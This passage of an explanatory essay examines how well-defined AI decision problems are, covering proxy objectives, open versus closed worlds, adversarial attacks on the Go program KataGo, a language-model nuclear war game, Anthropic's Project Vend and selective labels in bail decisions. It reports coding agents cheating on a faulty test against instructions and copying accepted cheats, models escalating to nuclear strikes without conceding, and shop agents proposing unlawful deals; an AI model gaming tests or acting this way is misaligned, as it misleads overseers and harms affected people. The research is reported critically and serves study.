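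Leaving something out is therefore not always harmful. Neth shows that it eventually is if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and losing it entirely would make things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. For example, if no gain in bus speed could make up for night workers losing every affordable way to reach their jobs, the council should not tell a program to maximise speed without limit. The result does not predict how soon the harm begins. Neth's most practical remedy is to stop optimising when things seem to be getting worse, which requires only a rough sense of whether they are improving. A target with an end point has a similar effect, because optimisation stops once the number is good enough.

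The alternative of adding the missing goals to the score brings back the problem of rates. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of small training runs, describes a system that answered questions by searching documents. Verma rewarded it with a weighted sum of correctness and several good habits, such as basing answers on the documents it found, keeping costs down and not repeating searches. The total score looked good throughout, but the share of exactly correct answers fell as the habits improved, because the system could gain points more easily from the habits than from accuracy.

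Verma's solution was to make the other rewards depend on correctness:

R = F + F × s(F) × (points for good habits),

where F measures from 0 to 1 how closely the answer matches the correct one, and s(F) = 1/(1 + e^(−F)). A completely wrong answer earns nothing, however cheaply the system produced it. A perfect answer earns 1 plus about 73 per cent of the points for habits. A council could do something similar by refusing to consider any scheme that leaves night workers stranded, instead of giving their access to work a weight that faster buses might outweigh.

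A program could check every term in the failed sum, which illustrates Verma's wider point that a score can be quick and exact to compute and still be the wrong goal. Verma rates the gap between score and goal as small for mathematics problems with known answers, moderate for answering questions by search, and large for filling in web forms, where a system that earns points for each field may never submit the form. These ratings are one practitioner's judgement, but they are a useful warning against assuming that a task is well-defined because it can be checked automatically.

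### When passing the test becomes the objective

Reward hacking is earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, with 20,111 AI agents that write software. Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents had instructions not to bypass the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the faulty test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing a program that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

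Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams and told them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In the first round, before any agent could see a teammate's work, 33 per cent cheated. In a further experiment, Vaid traced the increase to the sentence about acceptance. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it. The instructions included a rule against cheating in every case. The extra sentence only described the grading, yet many agents took passing the tests as their objective and broke the rule.

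Cheating also spread between agents. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, against 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly stopped the spread. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that any visible cheat also shows them code that passes. A note admitting that the test was faulty cut copying from 86 to 44 per cent for GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent for Luna.

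By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a cheat that the test accepted. So whether a flawed objective leads to a bad result depends partly on the system.

The percentages do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Every task was a programming problem that an honest agent could not pass, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Cheating also did not always carry over to new problems. In networks of 256 agents where it had spread on one problem, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it. The study is still relevant to judging how well defined the objective is in software work. A set of tests returns a quick verdict, as a proof checker does, but it examines only a sample of what a program should do. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, which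 are harder to exploit but still only a proxy for whether the program does what it should.

### Targets that misstate the aim

In the simple model above, the proxy's errors were random, but errors in data about people often follow a pattern. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then decide how to treat that person. It distinguishes the construct, which the decision-maker cares about, from the target variable, which the system predicts. A court deciding whether to release a defendant before trial cares about future crime, but its data record arrests. An employer cares about good work, but one hiring system predicts sales for sales staff, one-year retention for flight attendants and client ratings for tutors.

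Suppose 30 per cent of the people released in each of two districts commit another crime. Police catch 60 per cent of these reoffenders in one district and 30 per cent in the other, so the rates of re-arrest are 18 and 9 per cent. A system that predicts arrests perfectly will rate people in the first district as twice as dangerous, although both districts have the same rate of reoffending. More data would not help, because the system already predicts its target, re-arrest, correctly.

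People also change their behaviour in response to a target. Job applicants fill their CVs with words from the advertisement. A proposal in the United States would have allocated donor kidneys partly by how many years of life each patient would gain. This would have given patients with failing kidneys less reason to look after them, because they would have had a better chance of a transplant if their kidneys failed while they were younger. Wang and colleagues list this as one reason the proposal was rejected.

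They checked eight widely used systems for seven faults, including a mismatched target and vulnerability to gaming, and found at least partial evidence of every fault in every system. They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. The evidence is uneven, and much of it comes from closely related systems or the researchers' own reasoning, partly because vendors publish so little. It gives people good reason to ask a developer how the target differs from the aim, but is weaker support for assuming that the difference is always serious.

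### Goals without a common measure

Judges sometimes disagree even when they have the same facts and no proxy is involved. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, trace many such disputes to vagueness, which they illustrate with the old puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap if someone removes one grain at a time. Some philosophers hold that the boundary lies at an exact number of grains, but nobody knows that number. Others think the number depends on how a community uses the word "heap", and still others think nothing in the world favours one boundary over another.

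These views suggest different responses when councillors cannot agree on a "fair" charge. If a fair charge exists but is unknown, more evidence should help, and an AI system might learn it from residents' choices. If the councillors mean different things by "fair", they need to settle on a definition. If no fact could settle the question, more data will not end the dispute, and some residents may reasonably reject any formula. Dobbe and colleagues argue that AI developers tend to adopt one of these responses without noticing, and that they cannot work out which is right through mathematics alone. In their view, the people affected have to deliberate about it.

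The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be on a par, meaning that they matter about equally, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. A small improvement to one option can test whether the two are exactly equal. Suppose a councillor cannot choose between a scheme that saves commuters time and one that protects hospital visits. If the schemes were exactly equal, taking ten cents off the charge in one would decide the matter. If the councillor is still torn, they were not equal. They may be on a par, or one may be better without the councillor knowing which. The test cannot distinguish these cases, which is a real weakness because the councillor needs more information if one scheme is better, but simply has to choose if they are on a par.

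The council has to choose anyway, and any choice implies a rate that a program can then apply, which works well for a run of similar cases. But if the options were on a par, the council created the rate by choosing rather than discovering it, so the rate carries little authority when a new case affects different people. Dobbe and colleagues offer an argument without measurements, and it is unknown how often real decisions involve parity. For placement, it is enough to record that judges still disagree after agreeing on the facts and definitions, since a numerical target would hide that disagreement without resolving it.

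### People chase proxies too

These faults are older than computers. Teachers teach to the test, and university departments that count publications get more papers but not always better research. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is noisy, costly and often biased, and that a judge relying on intuition doesn't have to state a goal. A flawed target may be better than leaving the decision to an official whose target is unstated.

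How far this defends an AI system depends partly on how many options the system searches. Suppose an official judges plans with ρ = 0.5 and compares 10 of them, while a program uses a worse proxy, with ρ = 0.3, but compares 1,000. In the simple model, the program's choice is worth more, at 0.97 against the official's 0.77. If one plan in 1,000 is a trick of the kind described earlier, the official's result barely changes, at 0.75, but the program's falls to −0.27. A proxy that has worked well for people for years may therefore fail when a machine starts to use it. Neth gives two similar reasons to be especially concerned about AI. Developers optimise very hard when they train systems, and one widely used system can repeat the same mistake everywhere.

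People can also argue about a target while they use it. Wang and colleagues value this in human decision-making because a formula applies one definition of fairness to everyone and leaves less room to revisit it. This is an advantage, but it isn't exclusive to people. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a bad test every time, and many officials have met bad targets without objecting.

Few studies compare people and machines directly. Wang and colleagues cite work by Dressel and Farid, who found that people with little or no training in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. That finding concerns accuracy in predicting a given target, and doesn't show what happens when people and machines each optimise a flawed target as hard as they can. An organisation that defends its AI system by pointing to human failings should therefore find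 out which proxy its staff follow now, and how often they set it aside when it leads to an absurd result.

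## Judging whether the rules and the available actions are fixed

Even a perfect objective can rank only the outcomes that somebody has thought of. The next step in placing a decision on the range from well-defined games to open-ended policy is to judge whether its rules and available actions are fixed. The two belong together because people often find new actions in gaps in the rules.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage described a decision in which the rules and the available actions are both fixed. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Each action has one outcome if the egg is good and another if it is rotten, so a table with six cells describes the whole decision. Savage called this kind of simplified picture a "small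 world".

Suppose a rotten egg in the bowl ruins the five good ones, and washing a saucer is as unwelcome as losing a fifth of an egg. If p is the chance that the egg is rotten, the cook's expected losses, counted in eggs, are:

- 5p for using the bowl
- 0.2 for using the saucer
- 1 − p for throwing the egg away

The saucer is therefore best when p is between 4 and 80 per cent. Then a guest mentions that bad eggs tend to float, and there is a pan of cold water on the stove. The cook can now test the egg with almost no effort, but could not have found this option by calculating from the original table, because the table had no row for it.

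A decision takes place in a closed world if the decision-maker could, in principle, list every action and consequence in advance, and the rules connecting them stay the same. In an open world, actions or consequences that weren't on the list can still come up. Savage thought nobody could plan for every possibility even in a game of chess or a picnic, but the two are difficult for different reasons. Chess is a closed world with too many possibilities to compute. A picnic is open because a friend may suggest going to the museum instead, and a faster computer helps much less with that.

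### Unknown probabilities and missing options

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where the decision-maker knows the probability of each outcome, from uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown or don't exist. A cook who knows that one egg in 50 from this farm is rotten faces a risk and should use the bowl, while a cook who bought the eggs from a stranger faces uncertainty. But the table of actions and outcomes is still complete, so the second cook can use it to limit the worst possible loss. At worst, the cook loses the equivalent of 0.2 eggs by using the saucer, 1 by throwing the egg away and 5 by using the bowl.

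In many policy decisions, people don't know the probabilities, and much else is unknown too. *AI under great uncertainty* (Nordström, 2021) discusses decisions in which people don't know all the possible outcomes, all the options, or even where the problem begins and ends. The article is about governments making policy on AI, but the same kinds of uncertainty apply when AI systems make the decisions. It uses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's list, which separates uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about what is possible, how other agents will act, what one values, what the problem includes and what the words mean. More information can settle a question of fact without settling the others.

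A city planning a congestion charge can't list all the ways drivers will avoid paying it, because nobody has thought of some of them yet. The city's own options also depend on whether it wants to reduce traffic or air pollution, since cleaner buses would cut pollution but not traffic.

Nordström concludes that people can't expect time or new information to resolve this kind of uncertainty. That seems too pessimistic for decisions that many places make one after another. A city that introduces a charge after watching others run theirs for ten years will have seen most of the tricks people use to avoid it, though it may still encounter a new one.

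### How to tell whether a world is closed

One way to check whether people can list the options is to ask two planners to do it separately and compare their lists. The overlap gives an estimate of the total, in much the same way that ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose the first planner lists 12 ways to cut traffic, the second lists 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second planner has found two-thirds of the first planner's options. If she has also found two-thirds of all the options, there are 10 ÷ ⅔ = 15 in total, and the two lists together contain 14 of them. If only 3 options were on both lists, the same reasoning would give a total of 40, of which the planners would have found 19.

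The method tends to underestimate the total when the two planners think alike, and it misses ideas that neither would have. A large estimate is therefore a good sign that the action space is open, but a small one is only weak evidence that it is fixed.

How far to trust an AI's decisions also depends on whether a simulator can predict what each action leads to. A simulator of Go is exact, but a traffic simulator relies on measurements, and its errors accumulate. If it predicts each week's traffic correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it has a 36 per cent chance of being right for 20 weeks in a row (0.95^20). A program that compares thousands of plans will also tend to choose those whose benefits the simulator overestimates, as it would with a weak proxy.

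The rules and the available actions may change. An opponent in Go can surprise a player only with a legal move, but a court can strike down the city's exemption for residents, a parliament can cap the price, and a van company can start unloading at the edge of the zone and finishing its deliveries by bicycle. A driverless car faces the same problem when a police officer waves it through a red light. The city can ask who has the power to change the rules and how often they have used it.

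By these tests, toll collection is nearly closed, although some drivers will cover their number plates. Setting a price to meet a bus-speed target is fairly closed if the traffic simulator is good. Deciding whether to charge at all is open. The answers also depend on what the AI system can reach. A program that can send letters and sign contracts has far more actions available than one that can only change a price. People choosing a system's level of autonomy can define this reach formally.

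### A ladder of games

Games are useful for studying this because their designers can remove one simplifying condition at a time. Go is the simplest case because both players see the whole board, which game theorists call perfect information, and their interests are exactly opposed.

Poker players can't see each other's cards. A player who bets only with strong hands soon gives them away, so a good player has to bluff sometimes, and to choose when partly at random. One measure of such play is exploitability, which the researcher Sokota explains in *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, a news article from MIT's EECS department. A strategy's exploitability is how badly it does against the worst possible opponent, one who can't see the player's hand but knows how the player would act with any hand.

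In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses on average to an opponent who always chooses paper, because the opponent wins half the rounds and loses only a quarter. A player who chooses each option a third of the time can't lose on average to anyone. Every two-player game of opposed interests with finitely many strategies has a strategy that gives this kind of guarantee, and a program can look for it by playing against itself. Programs had beaten professionals at two-player poker by 2017 and at six-player poker by 2019.

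The guarantee no longer holds when the players' interests partly coincide. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow lane and pass safely if both keep right or both keep left. A program that trains with copies of itself may learn to keep right. It will then crash every time in a country where people keep left, even though it never crashed in training.

Hanley (2021), in *GAMES, game theory and artificial intelligence*, uses such distinctions to classify problems for machine learning. Hanley, a former submarine officer who wrote his doctorate on war games, argues that game theory's definitions of a solution can be used to identify the classes of problem for which a machine's "solution" will be suspect, and that AI developers have yet to use them this way. Machine solutions are safest to trust when good play doesn't depend on who the opponent is, as in two-player Go and poker. Most military and political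 problems are not of this kind. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, warns that most AI systems are based on models of a single decision-maker, which are poorly suited to situations that mix cooperation and competition.

The board game Diplomacy combines fixed rules with open-ended negotiation. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their written orders at the same time, and nobody has to keep a promise. Players choose from a finite list of orders but can write anything in their messages. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program, finished in the top 10 per cent of players who had entered more than one game in an online league. Cicero had also been trained on records of human games, which reflect some of the conventions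 that people follow. AI can evidently handle an open-ended conversation when it leads to a short list of legal orders and the map shows who is winning.

Unlike the rules of Go, which define the game, the rules of a war game are a designer's guess about how ships, armies and governments behave, and they may be wrong. According to *Planning for the Kamikazes* (Hanley, 2017), Admiral Chester Nimitz recalled in 1960 that officers at the US Naval War College had played out the war with Japan so often, and in so many ways, that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks. Hanley calls this an overstatement but agrees that the repeated games helped Nimitz follow events and adjust his strategy, even though the available actions did not include pilots deliberately crashing their aircraft into ships.

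In a war game that people run by hand, a player can at least propose a new move and ask an umpire to judge it. Hanley points out that in the computer simulations that largely replaced such games in the Pentagon, planners either fix the weapons and compare ways of using them, or fix the uses and compare weapons. They therefore miss how the two change together.

### A superhuman program with a weak spot

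When the rules and available actions are fixed, a machine can become extremely good without becoming reliable. The best evidence comes from well-defined games. KataGo is a Go program that anyone can download, and it is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but it couldn't see inside the network or make an illegal move.

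The first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It led KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer play. It won 99.9 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early and trained a new attacker.

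The new attacker found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring before KataGo defends it. Training the attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move.

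These attackers beat KataGo but are bad at Go, losing even to amateurs whom KataGo beats. Human experts have learned the ring trap and can use it without a computer's help to beat KataGo and several other programs.

Ordinary testing would probably not have found the weakness. If the trap arose by chance once in a million games, a test of 10,000 games would miss it 99 per cent of the time. But an opponent who knows the trap can set it in nearly every game. A long record of wins against ordinary opponents measures only a system's average result, not its worst.

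In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to repair the fault. KataGo's developer had already used the first, starting some of the program's practice games from examples of the trap. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each version. The results depend on how many positions KataGo examines before each move, because it plays better when it examines more.

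| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on trap positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same, attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

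The defences partly worked. The version of KataGo that practised on trap positions never lost to the original attacker, and more search usually helped. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research, reports that the attacker that won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version won only 27 per cent when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. But training a new attacker took much less compute than training the defender, in one case under 5 per cent as much. Another attacker, which did not use the ring, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and won 91 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions.

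In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that the ring can occur in an enormous number of combinations, and that an attacker has little reason to keep looking once it finds one that works. A defender therefore can't learn much about the remaining weaknesses from the latest attack. But most human players can learn the general idea from an example or two.

Tseng and colleagues infer that reliability will be even harder to achieve in open-ended work. That is likely true where somebody gains from finding a weak spot. Thousands of drivers look for ways to fool a toll camera, while a program that helps a forester choose which trees to plant has no such opponents. A council can make attacks harder to practice by not letting outsiders run copies of its software, but this is only partial protection, because the ring trap also worked against Go programs that the attacker had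 never played.

### A nuclear crisis under invented rules

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have stronger successors. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

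On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted what the other would do, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, which they saw as descriptions without the numbers.

| Value | Number of options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | 8 | Complete surrender, withdrawal, symbolic restraint |
| 0 | 1 | Return of all forces to their starting positions |
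| 3 to 100 | 11 | Protests, sanctions, border raids, all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 450 | 5 | Nuclear alerts and threats, a limited nuclear strike |
| 575 to 950 | 4 | Wider nuclear strikes, threats against cities |
| 1,000 | 1 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The simulation then moved territory towards the side that chose the higher action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A large enough lead won the game outright. Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that raised the action by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew the increase was unintended.

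In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and in 76 per cent at least one threatened to attack the other's cities or went further. Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 twice chose slightly less extreme actions that accidents then escalated to full nuclear war. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight concessions.

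Behaviour also changed with the scenario. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all 4 of its games without a deadline but won 6 of 8 with one. The median of the highest action it took in each game rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900 in games with a deadline. Claude won all 6 of its games without a deadline but only 2 of 6 with one.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear policy, and Andrew Reddie, who runs war games, praise the care in the design but reject the broader conclusions that some commentators drew. They argue that treating a contest between language models as a war game is a category error. Researchers run war games to see how people judge, argue and change their minds under pressure, and discussing the game with the players afterwards is essential. A game without people produces data about language models but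 little evidence of how human leaders would act.

Panda and Reddie also think people should have expected the models to escalate. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on enemies believing their threats. They express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them. Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible explanation and haven't tested it.

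Payne finds the absence of concessions puzzling and suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they feared for their reputations. The simulation's rules may also explain it. A side that makes a concession loses territory unless its opponent concedes at least as much. If one side launches a limited nuclear strike (450) and the other a major conventional attack (80), territory moves to the side that used the nuclear weapon. The models saw the results of earlier turns and could have learned from them that restraint loses territory.

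The scenarios with deadlines were more desperate in other ways too. In one, both leaders were told that the enemy was about to strike and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. GPT-5.2 also played only twelve games against other models, eight of them with deadlines. If its six wins had fallen at random among the twelve, all six would have been in deadline games about 3 per cent of the time.

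The 30 options left out moves that have mattered in real crises, including trades. In 1962 President Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by privately agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. A human player would probably have asked for a trade option, and the designer might have added it. According to an article on AI and war games in Defense One (2025), people learn partly from such exchanges between players and designers, and it is unclear what they would learn from an exchange with an AI player.

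The 95 per cent figure therefore doesn't predict what would happen in a real crisis, even one in which AI systems advised both sides. Because the code is public, anyone could narrow down the causes by changing the scoring so that nuclear use loses territory, adding a trade to the list of actions, and running the games again. If the models still never made a concession, the scoring would be a poor explanation.

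The finding that GPT-5.2 was restrained in some scenarios and aggressive in others depends much less on the rules. It shows that a test in calm conditions wouldn't have revealed how the model behaves in desperate ones. This matters to any government that consults a model during a crisis, because the model's habits then affect the crisis. To that extent, Panda and Reddie's objection goes too far. A better way to study these habits is to have people and models play the same game. Payne cites a 2024 study that did this with a crisis between the United States and China, and describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the national security experts. Both groups played under the same invented rules, so the rules alone don't account for the difference.

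### Turning diagnosis into a game

People can also fix the rules and available actions of an open-ended task so that they can measure how well a machine does it. Microsoft AI did this with medical diagnosis in a study published in *Science* in October 2026 and summarised in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it reports 80 per cent for the system and 47 per cent for the physicians.

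A case published in a medical journal already has an agreed diagnosis, so the objective is clear. The player can ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis, and a written record determines what the player learns. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the Microsoft paper that introduced MAI-DxO, describes a game of this kind. A language model held the case file and revealed each finding only when the player asked for it. If the player ordered a test that wasn't in the file, the model made up a plausible result, so even this game rested partly on guesses about what a real test would have shown.

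Asking questions and ordering tests is only part of a doctor's work. A doctor also physically examines the patient, notices that someone is limping or frightened, starts a treatment to see whether it helps, or sends the patient home with instructions to come back if the fever lasts. Patients forget symptoms, refuse scans and get worse while they wait. Journals also have little reason to publish the case of someone with a headache and nothing wrong, although family doctors see such people every week. The emergency cases in the *Science* study were more typical, but they were simulated too.

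The study is strong evidence that the system can work out a diagnosis when the findings are reliable and somebody else has collected them. The system's lead is too large to dismiss as an effect of the format. The study is much weaker evidence about running a clinic, where the possible next steps include actions that the game didn't offer.

### Customers who invent moves

A shop looks like a simple business game, with stock, prices and a balance to keep above zero. In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic worked with the testing company Andon Labs to have its model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's offices. The first trial, in 2025, lost money. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models had better tools for tracking stock and researching prices, and a second AI agent acted as chief executive. The shop expanded to other cities and mostly stopped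 losing money.

The shop's customers kept proposing things that nobody had planned for. One employee suggested a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The AI agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans trading in onion futures. When somebody reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered that person a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. In both cases, a customer's message created an option that the shop's designers had not considered, and a law from outside the shop applied to it.

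The customers were mostly Anthropic staff, many of whom enjoyed testing the system, so an ordinary shop would probably get fewer strange proposals. Stronger models have also replaced the ones used, and they may not repeat the mistake about onions. But customers will still make unexpected proposals, and a shopkeeper that can order nearly anything on the internet has a very large number of available actions for them to exploit.

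Anthropic found that written procedures helped more than the AI chief executive, which approved lenient treatment for customers far more often than it refused. For instance, the shopkeeper had to look up a new item's price and delivery time before quoting for it. This limited the available actions, since the shopkeeper could no longer promise a bargain on the spot. Customers paid higher prices and waited longer, but the shop could keep its promises.

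## Judging how fast, cheap and reliable the feedback is

A shopkeeper can see from the accounts whether the shop made money this month, but not what it would have made at other prices. Feedback on most decisions is similarly incomplete, so calling it good or bad is too coarse. Feedback varies in its delay, which is the time between making a decision and learning how it went, and in how much money, labour or harm it takes to get each result. It also varies in its noise, which is the part of a result that comes from luck, and in whether it shows what the rejected option would have brought.

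| Decision | Delay | Cost of a verdict | Noise | Comparison with the other option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move in Go | Hours at most | Almost nothing | Low | Yes, by replaying the position |
| Reading a number plate | Minutes to weeks | A clerk's time | Low | Yes, by looking at the photograph again |
| Monthly price of the congestion charge | Weeks | Low, once sensors are in place | Moderate | Partly, by trying another price later |
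| Releasing a defendant before trial | Months | Low in money, high if a crime follows | High | Only for people the judge releases |
| Whether to have a charge at all | Years | High | High | None |

Noise does little harm when feedback is quick and cheap, as in poker. When each reading takes a month, averaging out the noise is slow, and a city that needs 50 readings to tell two prices apart will wait more than four years. A missing comparison is harder to fix than noise, because collecting more of the same records doesn't supply it.

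### What a bail judge never learns

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial. If the judge releases him, the court finds out within months whether he came back for his hearing and whether the police arrested him again. If he stays in jail, nobody learns what he would have done, so a judge who jails too many people sees no evidence of the mistake.

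*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this difficulty. A label is the recorded outcome that a program learns from, such as "returned" or "did not return", and labels are selective when earlier decisions determined which cases have one. Suppose 100 defendants have identical court records. The judge releases the 60 whose families have come to court, and 6 of them, or 10 per cent, miss their hearing. Of the 40 kept in jail, 12 would have missed theirs if released. The true rate is 18 per cent, but a program that learns from the court's records will estimate 10 per cent for all 100, because the records don't show whose families came.

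The gap in the records is one-sided, as D'Amour (2025) found while advising a company that made very small loans and describes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. He could check whether the borrower had repaid when a program would have refused a loan that an officer approved, but not when the program would have approved one that the officer refused, because no loan was made. Defaults appear in the lender's accounts, while wrong refusals harm the applicants, so a lender that rates a program by its default rate alone will tend to favour one that refuses too many people.

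A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how much feedback can be missing. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on a defendant's age and criminal record. The scores lead to a recommendation either to require cash bail, a deposit the defendant must pay to be released, or to release the defendant on a signed promise. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the scores and recommendation. In the 943 cases where the judge didn't see them, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation 284 times. In 195 of these, the judge released a defendant for whom the recommendation was cash bail, so the court knows how the defendant behaved after release without bail. In the other 89, the judge required cash bail when the recommendation was release on a promise,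 so the court doesn't know how the defendant would have behaved without bail.

A randomised trial avoids part of the problem. In an invented example, two judges each decide on a random group of 1,000 defendants. The first, who sees no scores, releases 750 people, of whom 150 offend and 600 behave. The second, who sees scores, releases 720, of whom 130 offend and 590 behave. Random assignment makes the number who would behave if released, B, about equal in the two groups. The first judge wrongly releases 150 people and wrongly detains B − 600, making B − 450 mistakes. The second wrongly releases 130 and wrongly detains B − 590, making B − 460. B is unknown, but it cancels when we subtract one total from the other, so the scores prevented 10 mistakes.

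In Dane County, the judge agreed with the recommendation about 6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but Ben-Michael and colleagues detected no change in the rate of mistakes. The recommendation was harder to evaluate on its own because it had never decided a case, so each case without an outcome could count for or against it. The researchers could still calculate its best and worst possible results. They found the recommendation alone did significantly worse than the judge on missed hearings and violent crime, and it recommended bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble. A large language model also did worse than the judge, though models have improved a great deal since.

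Even without running an experiment, a court that assigns cases to judges at random can use its most lenient judges to estimate how many defendants would offend if all were released. If a judge releases 90 per cent of defendants and 20 per cent of those offend, the rate for all defendants must lie between 18 and 28 per cent, depending on how many of the jailed tenth would have offended. If a judge releases 60 per cent and 15 per cent of those offend, the range is 9 to 49 per cent. A lender can narrow the equivalent range for defaults by approving a few applicants it would normally refuse, though some of them won't repay.

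### Kind and wicked environments

Selective labels are one of several ways in which experience can mislead. In 2001 the psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the term "wicked", in a different sense from Rittel and Webber's, for learning environments where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a "kind" environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and people can tell which action or judgement each outcome bears on.

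Hogarth's example was a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was famous for predicting typhoid before symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues, and his predictions were always right because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was giving them the disease. Each correct prediction made him more confident in the method.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, compare the cases a person learns from with the cases to which he applies the lesson. They imagine a manager who hires people on the strength of a test. If past and present applicants are alike, the environment is kind, even if the test predicts performance imperfectly. It can become wicked in several ways:

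- The manager never hires anyone who scores below 10, so he can't find out how such people would have done.
- New employees get excellent mentors, so they do well whatever the test is worth.
- The local university lowers its admission standards and the best candidates stop applying, but the manager doesn't notice.

A noisy environment can still be kind. Hogarth and colleagues point out that heavy noise may even make predictions worse than a wicked environment would. But random noise averages out as cases accumulate, while a systematic mismatch between the two sets of cases does not. If the mentors are responsible for the good results, a thousand more hires will only make the manager more confident in his test.

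Suppose a city surveys drivers in the centre's car parks about the new congestion charge. The survey misses everyone who stayed at home because of the charge. Collecting ten thousand answers would make the result more precise but not more accurate, whether a clerk or an AI system counted them. An AI system can also create its own wicked environment, much as the physician did. If a lending program charges risky borrowers higher interest, it will push some of them into default, and the records will then appear to confirm its predictions.

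### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders, who often think of a single plan, picture how it would go and act on it successfully. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular cues, meaning signs that reliably indicate what is happening or about to happen. The expert must also have had a chance to learn these cues through long practice with rapid and clear feedback.

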